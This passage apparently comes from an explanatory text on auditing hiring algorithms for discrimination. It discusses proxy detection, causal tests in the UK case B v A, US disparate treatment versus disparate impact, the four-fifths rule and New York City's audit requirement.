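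Statistical tests are more useful for finding proxies that consist of several features. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither attendance at the school nor age identifies men, but a requirement to have attended it *and* be above a certain age may exclude all women. Weerts and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the attribute from sets of features, using the same type of model as the system under audit. If a set predicts the attribute well, the auditor may be able to argue in law that the set is a proxy, but also has to show that the system uses it to somebody's disadvantage.

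Causal dependence can also be too broad a test. In the UK case *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that this would not have happened if she had been a man. The tribunal rejected her claim because the end of the relationship was the reason for the dismissal, and her sex was only part of the background. A test for the total effect of sex would have flagged the decision. The courts instead ask whether the attribute, or a criterion tied to it, significantly influenced the decision as a reason, which is closer to judging causal paths separately.

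US law treats proxies differently. Weerts and colleagues write that disparate treatment, the counterpart of direct discrimination, requires intent or an explicit classification. Most scholars therefore assume that a model avoids it if its features exclude the protected attribute and were not chosen to disadvantage a group. A claimant would usually have to challenge an unintended proxy as disparate impact, which focuses on group outcomes and allows the employer to offer a justification. In the usual screening test, as Morla and colleagues describe it, every group's selection rate must be at least four fifths of the highest group's. One of their 34 combinations failed because the model advanced 50.0% of candidates with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77.

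The employer's first rule, hiring only nurses, gives a ratio of 0.25, so the employer would have to justify it, although changing a candidate's stated gender never changes the decision. The second rule, hiring people in jobs typical of their gender, gives a ratio of 1, but it explicitly uses every candidate's gender. The federal employment statute, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann quote it, prohibits making sex "a motivating factor" in a decision even if other factors also contributed. New York City separately requires employers to publish the ratios of automated hiring tools every year, and the second rule's ratio would show no disparity.
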